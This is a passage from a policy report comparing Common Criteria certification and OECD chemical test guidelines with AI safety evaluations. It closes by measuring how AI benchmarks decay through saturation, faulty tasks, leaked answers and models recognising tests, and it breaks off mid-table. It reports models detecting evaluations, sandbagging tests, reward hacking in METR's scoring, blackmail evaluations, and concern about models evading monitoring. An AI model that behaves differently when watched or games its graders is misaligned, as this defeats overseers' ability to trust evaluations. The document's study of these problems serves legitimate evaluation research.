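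They then examined whether products certified at higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, using a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. The level was almost uncorrelated with the number of known vulnerabilities (−0.02), but higher levels were associated with lower average severity (−0.28). The depth of the vulnerability analysis, one component of a level, had a slightly stronger association with lower severity (−0.34).

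This is the best statistical evidence in the scheme's favour, and it suggests that closer examination may prevent some of the worst flaws. However, vendors may seek high levels mainly for simple products, which would produce the same pattern even if evaluation achieved nothing. The researchers also had to leave out smart cards, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. They didn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so the results can't show how much certification improves security.

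### Patches and the fixed version

A vendor that changes a certified product can request a new evaluation or, if the change is minor, a maintenance update to the certificate. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products found to have vulnerabilities. One update, three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and revised the guidance to ensure the feature stayed switched off. In several updates, vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the evaluated part of the product, and the reasons were given only in a confidential document.

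A patch can also delay a certificate that a vendor is still seeking. Under American rules, a product's cryptographic algorithms generally need their own validation. Patel explains that if the vendor is shipping a version patched after this validation, the laboratory can't proceed with the old validation. A vendor that fixes a flaw quickly may therefore wait longer for its certificate.

A certificate that covered only one exact version of a model would be a serious problem for AI. Developers often retrain or adjust a model after release, sometimes because a test revealed dangerous behaviour. They would then have to choose between keeping the certificate and making the model safer.

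### Four reforms

The US stopped grading products by level around 2009. NIAP now requires what it calls exact conformance, meaning that every product of a given type must meet the same protection profile, with no requirements added or left out. The profiles also specify how laboratories should test each requirement. Vendors can no longer get approval by writing themselves an easy security target, a practice critics had complained about, and buyers can compare products more easily. In March 2025, NIAP's director put the number of products at more than 250 (Rolf 2025, *US NIAP Overview*).

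Detailed profiles can also exclude products for poor reasons. Patel describes a profile that requires a device to store its own security logs, which excludes any device without the storage to do so. Some profiles also require an analysis of random number generation that needs more raw data than a small device can store. The American reform therefore made the tests more relevant at first but fixed them in more detail, so their relevance depends on NIAP continuing to revise the profiles.

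In 2014 the members of the recognition arrangement limited which certificates they had to accept from one another. They had previously recognised any certificate up to level 4. Under the new text, they recognise levels 3 and 4 only for evaluations based on a collaborative protection profile, which experts from several countries and companies write together. They recognise other certificates only up to level 2. The members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, and they achieved this partly by giving up recognition of deeper evaluations.

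Britain went further in 2019, when its National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing certificates, though the UK still recognises those from other members. The centre has since developed an approach in which evaluators look for evidence that a vendor follows broad security principles when designing and maintaining a product.

The EU's scheme, EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025. It is based on Common Criteria and is voluntary unless another law requires it. Certificate holders must watch for new vulnerabilities and assess how they affect the product. A laboratory can also evaluate a company's patching procedure in advance, so some fixes don't have to wait for another evaluation.

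### Ossification or slow adaptation?

The requirements for particular products adapted, though slowly. Shapiro published his criticism of the Windows certificate in 2002. The US began to replace the levels in about 2009, the recognition arrangement changed in 2014, and exact conformance became part of the international standard only in its 2022 revision. But the old approach was eventually replaced by one that its main users thought was better.

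The fixed-version certificate is a stronger case of ossification. In 2006 Kurth was already calling for an agreed way to maintain certificates when products change. Twenty years later, Patel still lists the gap between the evaluated version and the one in use as a fault of the evaluation model itself. Meanwhile, software companies moved to frequent automatic updates. The certification requirement probably helped keep the old model in place, because vendors needed a certificate to sell to government whether or not it covered the version customers would run.

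The delay was partly due, though, to the lack of an agreed method for certifying a product that changes every week. The EU's procedure for evaluating patches in advance might become one. If it does, further delay would be better evidence of ossification than the delay of the previous twenty years, because countries that kept the old model would have a usable replacement.

Mutual recognition did not stop the US from acting alone. It began its reform about five years before the arrangement changed, and NIAP lists a product with a foreign certificate only if the product meets a profile that NIAP accepts. The US could do this because its government is a very large customer. If a small country required a stricter AI test, developers might choose to stay out of its market.

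### Smart cards

Smart cards provide the best defence of Common Criteria. They account for about a third of all certificates, and 97% of them reach level 4 or higher. European authorities, chip makers, card companies and laboratories meet regularly in an expert group to discuss new attacks. They maintain a partly confidential catalogue of attack methods, along with guidance on rating the time, skill and equipment an attack requires. Evaluators have to consider the current methods, so the tests can become harder without any change to the standard.

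Re-evaluation is also more frequent. Janovsky and colleagues note in *Chain of trust* that German and Dutch authorities require a new evaluation every 18 months for the oldest certificate in a chain of combined products, so a card maker can't rely indefinitely on an old evaluation of the chip inside its card.

This arrangement suits smart cards particularly well. There are few chip makers, and their main customers, such as banks and passport agencies, lose money or public trust if a card fails. These customers therefore have a strong reason to want strict evaluations, even though the vendor pays for them. Frontier AI also has few developers, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not its customers.

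Even so, a similar group could maintain a catalogue of attacks for AI red-teaming. A regulator could require developers to test against the current edition, so the tests could change from month to month while the rule stayed the same. The group would need members who don't work for developers, and evaluators should also try attacks that aren't in the catalogue. Researchers working outside the certification process found both ROCA and EUCLEAK, flaws that affected smart-card chips, the most carefully tested products in the scheme.

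## The record of OECD chemical test guidelines and mutual acceptance of data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 countries, publishes guidelines for testing whether a chemical irritates the eyes, causes cancer or does other harm. Since 1981 its members have had to accept one another's results from these tests, much as Common Criteria members accept one another's certificates. This saves companies a lot of repeated testing, but it also gives established tests an advantage over new ones. Critics fear the same will happen with AI safety evaluations.

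### The 1981 decision

On 12 May 1981 the OECD's governing Council adopted a decision on the mutual acceptance of data. According to the OECD, the first part requires each member country, when it assesses a chemical, to accept data from tests done in any other member country if they followed an OECD guideline and the principles of good laboratory practice. The second part only recommends that countries use the guidelines in their own testing. Countries outside the OECD can also join, and by 2019 Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had done so.

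Good laboratory practice covers how a laboratory runs a study, including how it calibrates equipment and keeps records. Governments introduced it in the 1970s after regulators received fraudulent data. The test guideline specifies the scientific method for the study. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* points out that regulators don't have to re-examine the method behind each study, because their countries have already agreed on it.

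Each government still decides which data it requires and what to do about the results, so two countries can look at the same study and reach different decisions. An AI agreement could work the same way, with governments sharing test results but setting their own limits on what a model may do.

### What the arrangement saves

*Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that the OECD's chemical safety programme saves governments and industry a net €309.5 million a year. The estimate dates from 2019 and relies on data from 2016–18, but the OECD still uses it on its website.

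Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the savings. A company spends about €21.5 million on testing a new pesticide, which it sells in an average of 3.5 regions. The OECD assumed that without common guidelines, each region would refuse 35% of the data from elsewhere. The company would then have to repeat 35% of its testing for each of the other 2.5 regions, at a cost of 2.5 × 0.35 × €21.5 million, or €18.8 million. For the 11 new pesticides in a typical year, that comes to €206.9 million. The OECD made similar calculations for biocides and industrial chemicals, added some savings on paperwork, and subtracted the €8.4 million cost of running the programme.

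The OECD also estimates that its work spares 32,702 animals a year in the testing of new industrial chemicals alone. It attributes 22,801 of these to mutual acceptance and the rest to methods that predict a chemical's effects from its structure or from data on similar chemicals.

The refusal rates of 30% for industrial chemicals and 35% for pesticides and biocides come from surveys of the companies concerned. The OECD considers them conservative, since regulators might refuse more data from unfamiliar methods. They are still guesses about a world without the agreement, and halving them would halve the savings from avoided pesticide tests. Even then, the savings would be many times the cost of the programme. More importantly, the calculation leaves out any harm from using old methods for longer, so the €309.5 million would be the same even if common guidelines delayed a better test by five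 years.

### Why a new method starts at a disadvantage

The right to acceptance covers only methods that have a guideline. A company can submit results from other methods, and *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* (Čavoški, Holden and Lee, 2026) finds that EU laws can largely accommodate them. But each regulator decides whether to accept the results, and one that refuses can ask for the guideline test, so the company may have to pay for both tests. As in the ten-market example, a company that sells in many countries has a reason to keep using the old test until the last country accepts the new one.

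The risk of having to repeat a test matters more when the old test is expensive. The OECD estimates that a skin irritation study costs about €2,200, so a company could easily afford to repeat one. A repeated-dose study costs about €316,000 and takes much longer. The risk is therefore the strongest deterrent when companies test for complex harms, such as organ damage from repeated exposure. Non-animal methods have also had the most trouble gaining acceptance for these harms, although this is partly because the methods are less mature.

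Regulators lose out too, because they have little chance to learn how far they can trust a new method when few companies submit results from it.

### From the laboratory to a guideline

A new method normally goes through six steps:

1. Scientists develop the method and show that it works in their own laboratory. A member country, the European Commission or the OECD's secretariat must then propose it, because nobody else is allowed to.
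2. Several laboratories try the method on the same chemicals. This validation shows whether they get consistent results and whether the results are relevant to the hazard.
3. Independent experts review the evidence.
4. The national coordinators, who represent their countries in the guideline programme, reach a consensus on the text. They meet every April.
5. The OECD adopts the guideline, and members must accept data from studies that follow it.
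6. Regulators explain how companies can use the method under their own laws.

According to *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century*, adopting a test guideline takes at least two years even if the method needs no further validation. The whole process often takes more than ten, so the science in a new guideline may be over a decade old. Agreeing on how to validate methods also took a long time. *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines* traces the shared criteria from a 1996 workshop in Sweden to a 2005 OECD guidance document.

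Careful validation is justified because a method may work well only in the laboratory that invented it, perhaps thanks to the skill of its staff. A country that must accept data from laboratories abroad needs to know that the method works there too. Mutual acceptance therefore increases the proof a method needs before anyone has a right to rely on it.

AI evaluators could probably do the technical part much faster. Several government institutes could run the same automated test on the same model within weeks, without waiting for animals to fall ill or cells to grow. But getting ten governments to agree on the test might still take years.

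### The lethal-dose test

Guideline 401, which the OECD adopted in 1981, described the classical test for acute toxicity. Laboratory staff gave groups of animals different doses of a chemical and estimated the dose that would kill half of them (the LD50). OECD (2001) said that critics attacked this test more heavily than any other on animal welfare grounds. In 1988 the FDA stated that the scientific community agreed the test was not needed to determine acute toxicity.

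The OECD adopted three alternatives over the next ten years. Under guideline 420 (1992), staff look for clear signs that a higher dose would kill instead of waiting for deaths. Under guideline 423 (1996), they give a fixed dose to a few animals at a time and use the number of deaths to decide the next step. Under guideline 425 (1998), they usually dose one animal at a time, raising the next dose if the animal survives and lowering it if the animal dies. CCAC's *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity* reports that guidelines 420 and 423 each reduced the number of animals per test from 25 to between 5 and 9.

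Guideline 401 nevertheless stayed in force for ten years after the OECD adopted the first alternative. Until then, a company could choose the old test and still have a right to have its data accepted. Countries had some reason to wait, although the delay looks like ossification. According to OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), the 1992 version of guideline 420 used toxicity thresholds that differed from those that countries later agreed on. The OECD published a revised version of guideline 420 on 17 December 2001 and deleted guideline 401 exactly one year later.

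Deleting the guideline reversed the incentive, because no country was then obliged to accept a new study done by the old method. A company that ran one faced the same risk as a company using an unapproved method. Mutual acceptance had helped keep the classical test in use, but it also allowed the OECD to withdraw support for the test in all member countries at once.

The change was modest, since all three replacements still use animals and two still count deaths. The third, guideline 420, is used less than it could be. *New supporting data to guide the use of evident toxicity* (2023) suggests that laboratories may avoid it because they find its signs of toxicity too subjective. More than thirty years after the OECD first adopted the guideline, its supporters have responded by publishing data to help laboratories recognise the signs.

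### Skin allergy tests

Some chemicals sensitise the skin, meaning the immune system learns to react to them and later contact causes a rash. Laboratories used to test for this on guinea pigs. In 2002 the OECD adopted guideline 429, the local lymph node assay, in which staff apply the chemical to the ears of mice and measure how much the immune cells in nearby lymph nodes multiply. The chemical counts as a sensitiser if the cells multiply at least three times as much as in untreated mice.

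Researchers then developed tests that need no animals, each of which covers one step in the development of an allergy. No single test was good enough to replace the mice, so researchers combined them. Guideline 497 has several such combinations, which the OECD calls defined approaches. The simplest, two out of three, uses these tests:

- The first measures how much the chemical binds to fragments of protein. The cut-off is an average loss of 6.38% of the fragments.
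- The second measures whether skin cells switch on a protective gene. The cut-off is 1.5 times the normal activity.
- The third measures whether immune cells display more of two proteins that appear when the cells become active.

Under the "two out of three" approach to testing for skin sensitisation, if two tests clearly agree, their shared result is final. A result near a cut-off doesn't count, because a repeat could easily fall on the other side. In the second test, for example, any value from 1.35 to 1.67 is uncertain. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) reports that the approach produced no firm result for 34 of 168 reference chemicals.

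Researchers described a combination of this kind in 2012. The OECD began work on a guideline in 2017 and published it on 14 June 2021, according to ESTIV's *OECD has published new guidelines* (2021). Four months later, the EU's chemicals agency published advice on how companies could use it, according to CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *'Important milestone'* (2021). Nine years therefore passed between the scientific paper and a right to acceptance, although the component tests also had to pass validation in that time.

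The 2021 guideline was also quite rigid, because it allowed only the tests it named. Other validated tests measured the same biological steps, but their developers had to show that each one could replace a named test, and the OECD didn't add any of them until 2025. An AI rule that listed particular software or question sets would have the same problem, even if it combined them sensibly.

### Judging a new test by an unreliable old one

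Researchers usually validate a new method by comparing its results with those of the animal test it would replace, which assumes that the animal test is right. Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, reviewed studies of how often an animal test, when repeated, put a chemical in the same hazard category. The table gives some of their figures.

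| Animal test | Most severe category | Intermediate categories | No hazard category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye irritation in rabbits | 73% | 33% and 16% | 94% |
| Skin irritation | 86% | 64% and 45% | 92% |
| Skin sensitisation in mice | 69% | 68% | 52% |

When one rabbit test put a chemical in the mildest category of eye irritants, another test did the same only 16% of the time. LD50 results also vary. Karmaus and colleagues cite a study of 1,885 chemicals that found a margin of about 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.7 in either direction. For a result of 250 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the margin runs from about 144 to 434, which includes the boundary at 300 between two hazard categories.

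Most animal tests never went through the kind of validation their replacements now face. According to Karmaus and colleagues, regulators adopted them largely on historical precedent.

This can block a better method. Suppose an old test sorts chemicals into harmful and harmless, errs at random, and gives the same answer on a repeat 70% of the time. If it is right with probability *q*, two runs agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². For this to equal 0.7, *q* must be about 0.82, assuming the test is right more often than not. A new test that was always right would then agree with the old one on only about 82% of chemicals, and a regulator who required 90% agreement would reject it.

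Consistent errors are even harder to deal with, because repeating the old test doesn't reveal them. To compare the skin tests with human results as well, the OECD's experts collected 2,277 human patch test results from publications going back to the 1950s. Most of the usable results didn't show whether a chemical was a sensitiser, usually because researchers had tried only one dose. The experts reached a conclusion for 66 chemicals, 11 of which were not sensitisers.

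In the following table, the first figure in each cell is the share of sensitisers that a method detected, and the second is the share of harmless chemicals that it cleared. The figures for the non-animal methods leave out results that the experts considered inconclusive or outside a method's range.

| Method | Compared with mouse results | Compared with human results |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | – | 94% / 22% |
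| Two out of three | 82% / 85% | 89% / 88% |
| Derek Nexus, a prediction program | 91% / 73% | 96% / 46% |

The mouse test found nearly all the chemicals that sensitise people, but it also wrongly flagged most of the harmless ones. The "two out of three" method did slightly better against human results than against mouse results. The prediction program cleared a much smaller share of harmless chemicals when judged against human results, perhaps because its developers had drawn on animal data, including results from the mouse test. A method that copies the old test's errors has an advantage if regulators validate it against the old test. The human comparison included at most 11 harmless chemicals, so the second figures in the last column are very uncertain.

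There was a dispute over whether the mouse test or the new cell tests were wrong about chemicals that dissolve easily in fat. Compared with the mouse results, the cell tests appeared to miss many sensitisers in this group. Most of the supposedly missed chemicals poisoned the cells, so they must have reached them, which counts against the explanation that too little had dissolved. Most of the mouse test's false positives, judged against human data, were also in this group, so the cell tests may have been right about some of the chemicals they had supposedly missed.

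The reproducibility figures may also understate how consistent the animal tests are. When the OECD's experts used only mouse studies that met strict quality criteria, repeat classifications agreed very well, except for borderline chemicals and a few where expert judgement had overruled the usual rules. However, the experts had repeat tests for few chemicals and called their conclusion preliminary.

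AI evaluators would have a similar problem if they judged a new test by how well it reproduced scores on an established benchmark. A test that revealed which models behave well only when they recognise the benchmark would give those models different scores from the benchmark, and so would be judged a worse test.

### Guideline updates and phase-out plans in 2025 and 2026

The guidelines do change. ICAPO (2025), a coalition of animal-protection groups that takes part in the OECD's work, counted 56 updates in June 2025. One added a method to guideline 497 for estimating the dose from which assessors calculate safe exposure. The OECD took comments on a second such method until January 2026 and adopted it by July. ICAPO's *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates* (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026) also lists two more non-animal tests for skin sensitisation and a new guideline for a cell test for gene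 damage.

The European Commission published a plan on 1 June 2026 to phase out animal testing of chemicals. A citizens' initiative with more than 1.2 million signatures prompted it. Mondaq's *The End Of Animal Testing?* describes 22 actions covering 15 areas of law, but the plan isn't binding. For the short-term actions, the Commission has committed to adopting measures or proposing legislation by the end of 2029. Čavoški and colleagues criticise the lack of firm phase-out dates against which progress could be judged.

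The Commission also insists that new methods protect people and the environment as well as current ones do. Its staff suggest two ways to show this. One is to compare a new method with traditional assessments, usually animal tests, but Čavoški and colleagues object that this would use a flawed model as the standard. The other is to estimate directly how likely and how severe harm to the population would be. This would avoid that problem, but governments would have to say openly how much risk they accept, which chemical regulators rarely do.

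In April 2025, the US FDA announced its own plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, a class of drugs made from immune proteins. A regulator can change its own requirements without waiting for an OECD consensus, but a company that sells the same drug abroad must still satisfy regulators there.

Evidence on which tests companies use is less encouraging than the list of new guidelines. Regulatory testing in the EU used more than 15 million animals between 2015 and 2023, almost 40% of them for chemical safety. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils roadmap to eliminate animal tests in chemical safety rules* reports that the Commission accepts that safety assessments still rely largely on animal tests. The animal figures cover many kinds of test, so they don't measure how much guideline 497 has reduced the use of mice.

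Čavoški and colleagues describe progress as "painfully slow" and attribute part of the delay to regulators' habits. EU chemicals law already allows animal tests only as a last resort, but some regulators don't know the new methods well enough to trust them. Acceptance also varies between agencies, and some people consider the European Food Safety Authority more open to data from new methods than others. This suggests that an informal preference can keep an old test in use even when the law allows a better one. It also means mutual acceptance of data doesn't account for the whole delay.

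### When countries can delete a test

The deletion of guideline 401 shows that countries can remove an entrenched test once they have recognised replacements. Deleting it earlier would have been difficult because regulators would still have wanted data on acute poisoning, but companies would have had no test whose results other countries had to accept. Each country could have asked for a different test, and companies might have used more animals than before. Deleting a test without a replacement would cause the same problems wherever the law requires data on a hazard. This conclusion rests on one deletion and on how the rules work, since the OECD didn't try deleting guideline 401 without a replacement.

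A recognised replacement doesn't always lead to the old test being withdrawn, however. In 2026, the OECD still lists the mouse test for skin sensitisation as a current guideline, five years after it adopted *Guideline No. 497*. That guideline describes the combined approaches as at least as informative as the mouse test for identifying sensitisers. There may be good reasons to keep the mouse test for some chemicals, such as those for which the new approaches give no firm answer. But a company can use the test more widely than that and still have a right to have its data accepted in every member country, unless national law restricts the test.

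Countries that agree on shared AI tests could set the date for withdrawing an old test when they adopt its replacement. They could also keep the old test only for models or risks that the new one can't assess. Until a replacement was ready, they could recognise results from any method that met common standards of validity and documentation, so that withdrawing a failed test wouldn't leave developers without an accepted way to comply.

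## Measurements of how quickly AI safety tests lose their value

AI tests become less informative over time because models reach the maximum score, auditors find faulty questions, answers leak into training data, or models detect that they are being tested. By contrast, the classical lethal-dose test did not become less accurate during the ten years that OECD countries kept it after adopting an alternative. Dates and figures are now available for the decline of several well-known AI tests.

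### From launch to ceiling

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025. It had 50 research-level mathematics problems that could take experts weeks, and Epoch kept all but two of them private. The best model at launch solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% in October (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% in January 2026 (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% two months later (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September, OpenAI claimed a score of 98% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Epoch measured 97.6% and declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The test had lasted 14 months, much less time than anyone would have expected from the scores in its first eight months.

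METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own, reached the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure about 14 months after it first published its method in March 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had expanded the task set only a little over three months earlier, in January.

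The UK AI Security Institute's network-attack range is a simulated company network in which a model must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026) reports that the average number of steps completed on a fixed budget rose from 1.7 for an August 2024 model to 9.8 for a February 2026 model. The best single run reached step 22. About a month after the paper was published, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

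A success rate of three in ten isn't saturation, so the range can still separate a model that sometimes succeeds from one that always does. The date when a model first completes the range also depends on how many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) evaluators let it use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the budget on the institute's range from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the largest budget. A regulator that tests with a small token budget might therefore think a test was far from saturation when it was close.

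### Faulty questions

SWE-bench is a coding benchmark made from real problems in open-source software. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it, and passes only if its code passes all of them. OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these tasks, three to a task, and in August 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard figure in announcements of new models. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities.

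OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required details the task never mentioned. One test required a function with a particular name, so a working fix failed if it used a different name.

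That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score was about 84%, and the best model already had 80.9%. Progress seemed to have slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but this was probably partly because honest scores had almost no room left to rise.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), explains that CAIS also moved its public dashboard to the benchmark because it expected a clearer signal. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers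 counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

If 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must be passing some of the broken ones, amounting to at least a tenth of all tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Others have unstated requirements that a model can meet only by guessing or remembering them. Anyone who had written SWE-bench Pro into a rule in February, on the best advice then available, would have had to replace it within the year.

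FrontierMath also contained errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across all tiers, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

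Tier 4 was therefore partly broken for most of its existence, and GPT-5.4 Pro was probably closer to the ceiling in March than its 38% score suggested. Astra saturated the corrected version after only 12 weeks. Better models saturate tests sooner, but they also make the tests easier to check. AI helped find the faults in Tier 4, and OpenAI says its own audits used AI agents to inspect tasks at a scale that would previously have been impractical.

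Scoring can also introduce faults. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Its reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. When METR stopped counting those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that such errors multiply. If a benchmark keeps 70% of the valid signal through task writing, 80% through user simulation and 75% through grading, only 42% remains (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75). The percentages are illustrative, and Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound, not a proven result. The paper also cites a review that found faulty tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

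### Leaked answers

The SWE-bench Verified audit is also the best-documented case of contamination. The tasks come from public code repositories that many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each model could reproduce either the original human fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Gemini could recite both when given only a task's identification number.

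It's harder to say how much this raised their scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the model's written reasoning mentioned a feature from a later version of the software. The tests required that feature, but the task didn't ask for it. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about that much in the previous six months. The tasks behind that rise needn't be the same 31, but memory could account for an improvement of that size.

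Contamination doesn't explain every high score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, but leaked answers would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see.

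### Models that recognise a test

New questions can fix faults and leaks in a test, but evaluation awareness is harder to fix because a model may still recognize a new test as a test.

In January 2026 Anthropic gave two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments that would have taken a long time, and declined to formally assess the model. It co-wrote a summary of the tests for the model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes about each model's testing. The summary doesn't count the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended.

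The model showed no misbehavior in Apollo's tests, so it would have passed under a rule that required those tests and considered only whether the model misbehaved.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the same model over three working days and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. It also measured evaluation awareness, with these results in Anthropic's system card:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
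|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Random guessing would give 50% in the second row. The newest model was the best at telling tests from real use but the least likely to mention it. Evaluators who counted only such remarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

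Later figures for OpenAI's models are open to the same doubt. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples and 0% of comparison samples, according to OpenAI's playbook. For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Forkast reports that the rate of remarks voicing such suspicion in Apollo's tests was 16%, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the model was less suspicious or that it wrote its suspicions down less often. METR (2026) observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that developers need to make sure further training isn't just making models better at evading monitoring, and that outsiders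 can't check this in an ordinary test before release.

The evidence on how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour is less alarming. Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals in Opus 4.6 that they associated with being tested, then repeated several evaluations. Weakening one signal moderately increased misbehaviour in the company's automated audits, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse, while weakening the others had smaller effects. In three tests of more dramatic misconduct, including blackmail, the rate stayed near zero. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the method reduced the model's awareness without eliminating it. Anthropic also points out that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse in real life, in which case the original results better reflect its real behaviour.

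METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and asked for deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) was more pessimistic about outside testing in general. It thinks governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control unless evaluators get deeper access, including to a model's internal computations.

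### A trial with laboratory novices

All of these measurements compare a test with its own past results or with other tests. Evaluators very rarely compare a test with the harm it is a proxy for. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) came close. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group.

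The primary outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did (*p* = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that difference was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059).

These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also seemed to get further through the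 intermediate steps. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 and weak evidence for a small one.

Benchmark results from the same months looked more alarming. Götting and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on their *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. In the trial, such a model mostly did not turn novices into fairly competent assistants, although these scores might suggest that it would.

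Both results can be right. Novices may not know what to ask, may not recognise a bad answer, and still have to do the physical work themselves. The benchmark measures what the model knows, which may matter more for someone who already has laboratory skills. But in this case the benchmark would have misled a regulator interested in novices into being too cautious.

The results of such a trial also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after their participants had finished, and by then developers had released several newer models. Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow and expensive. It would make more sense to run trials occasionally and use them to check which cheaper tests can be trusted.

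### Fourteen months and a five-year review

Suppose a rule names one test, and officials can replace it only at a scheduled review. A test that is informative for 14 months, like Tier 4, would be uninformative for 46 of every 60 months if reviews came every five years, and for 10 of every 24 months if they came every two years.

The next table repeats the calculation for other tests. For SWE-bench Verified, the useful life runs from publication to OpenAI's audit, which overstates it because the faults were there from the start. For SWE-bench Pro, it is the eight months in which scores rose to 80.3%.

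| Test | Useful life (months) | Uninformative under a five-year cycle | Uninformative under a two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
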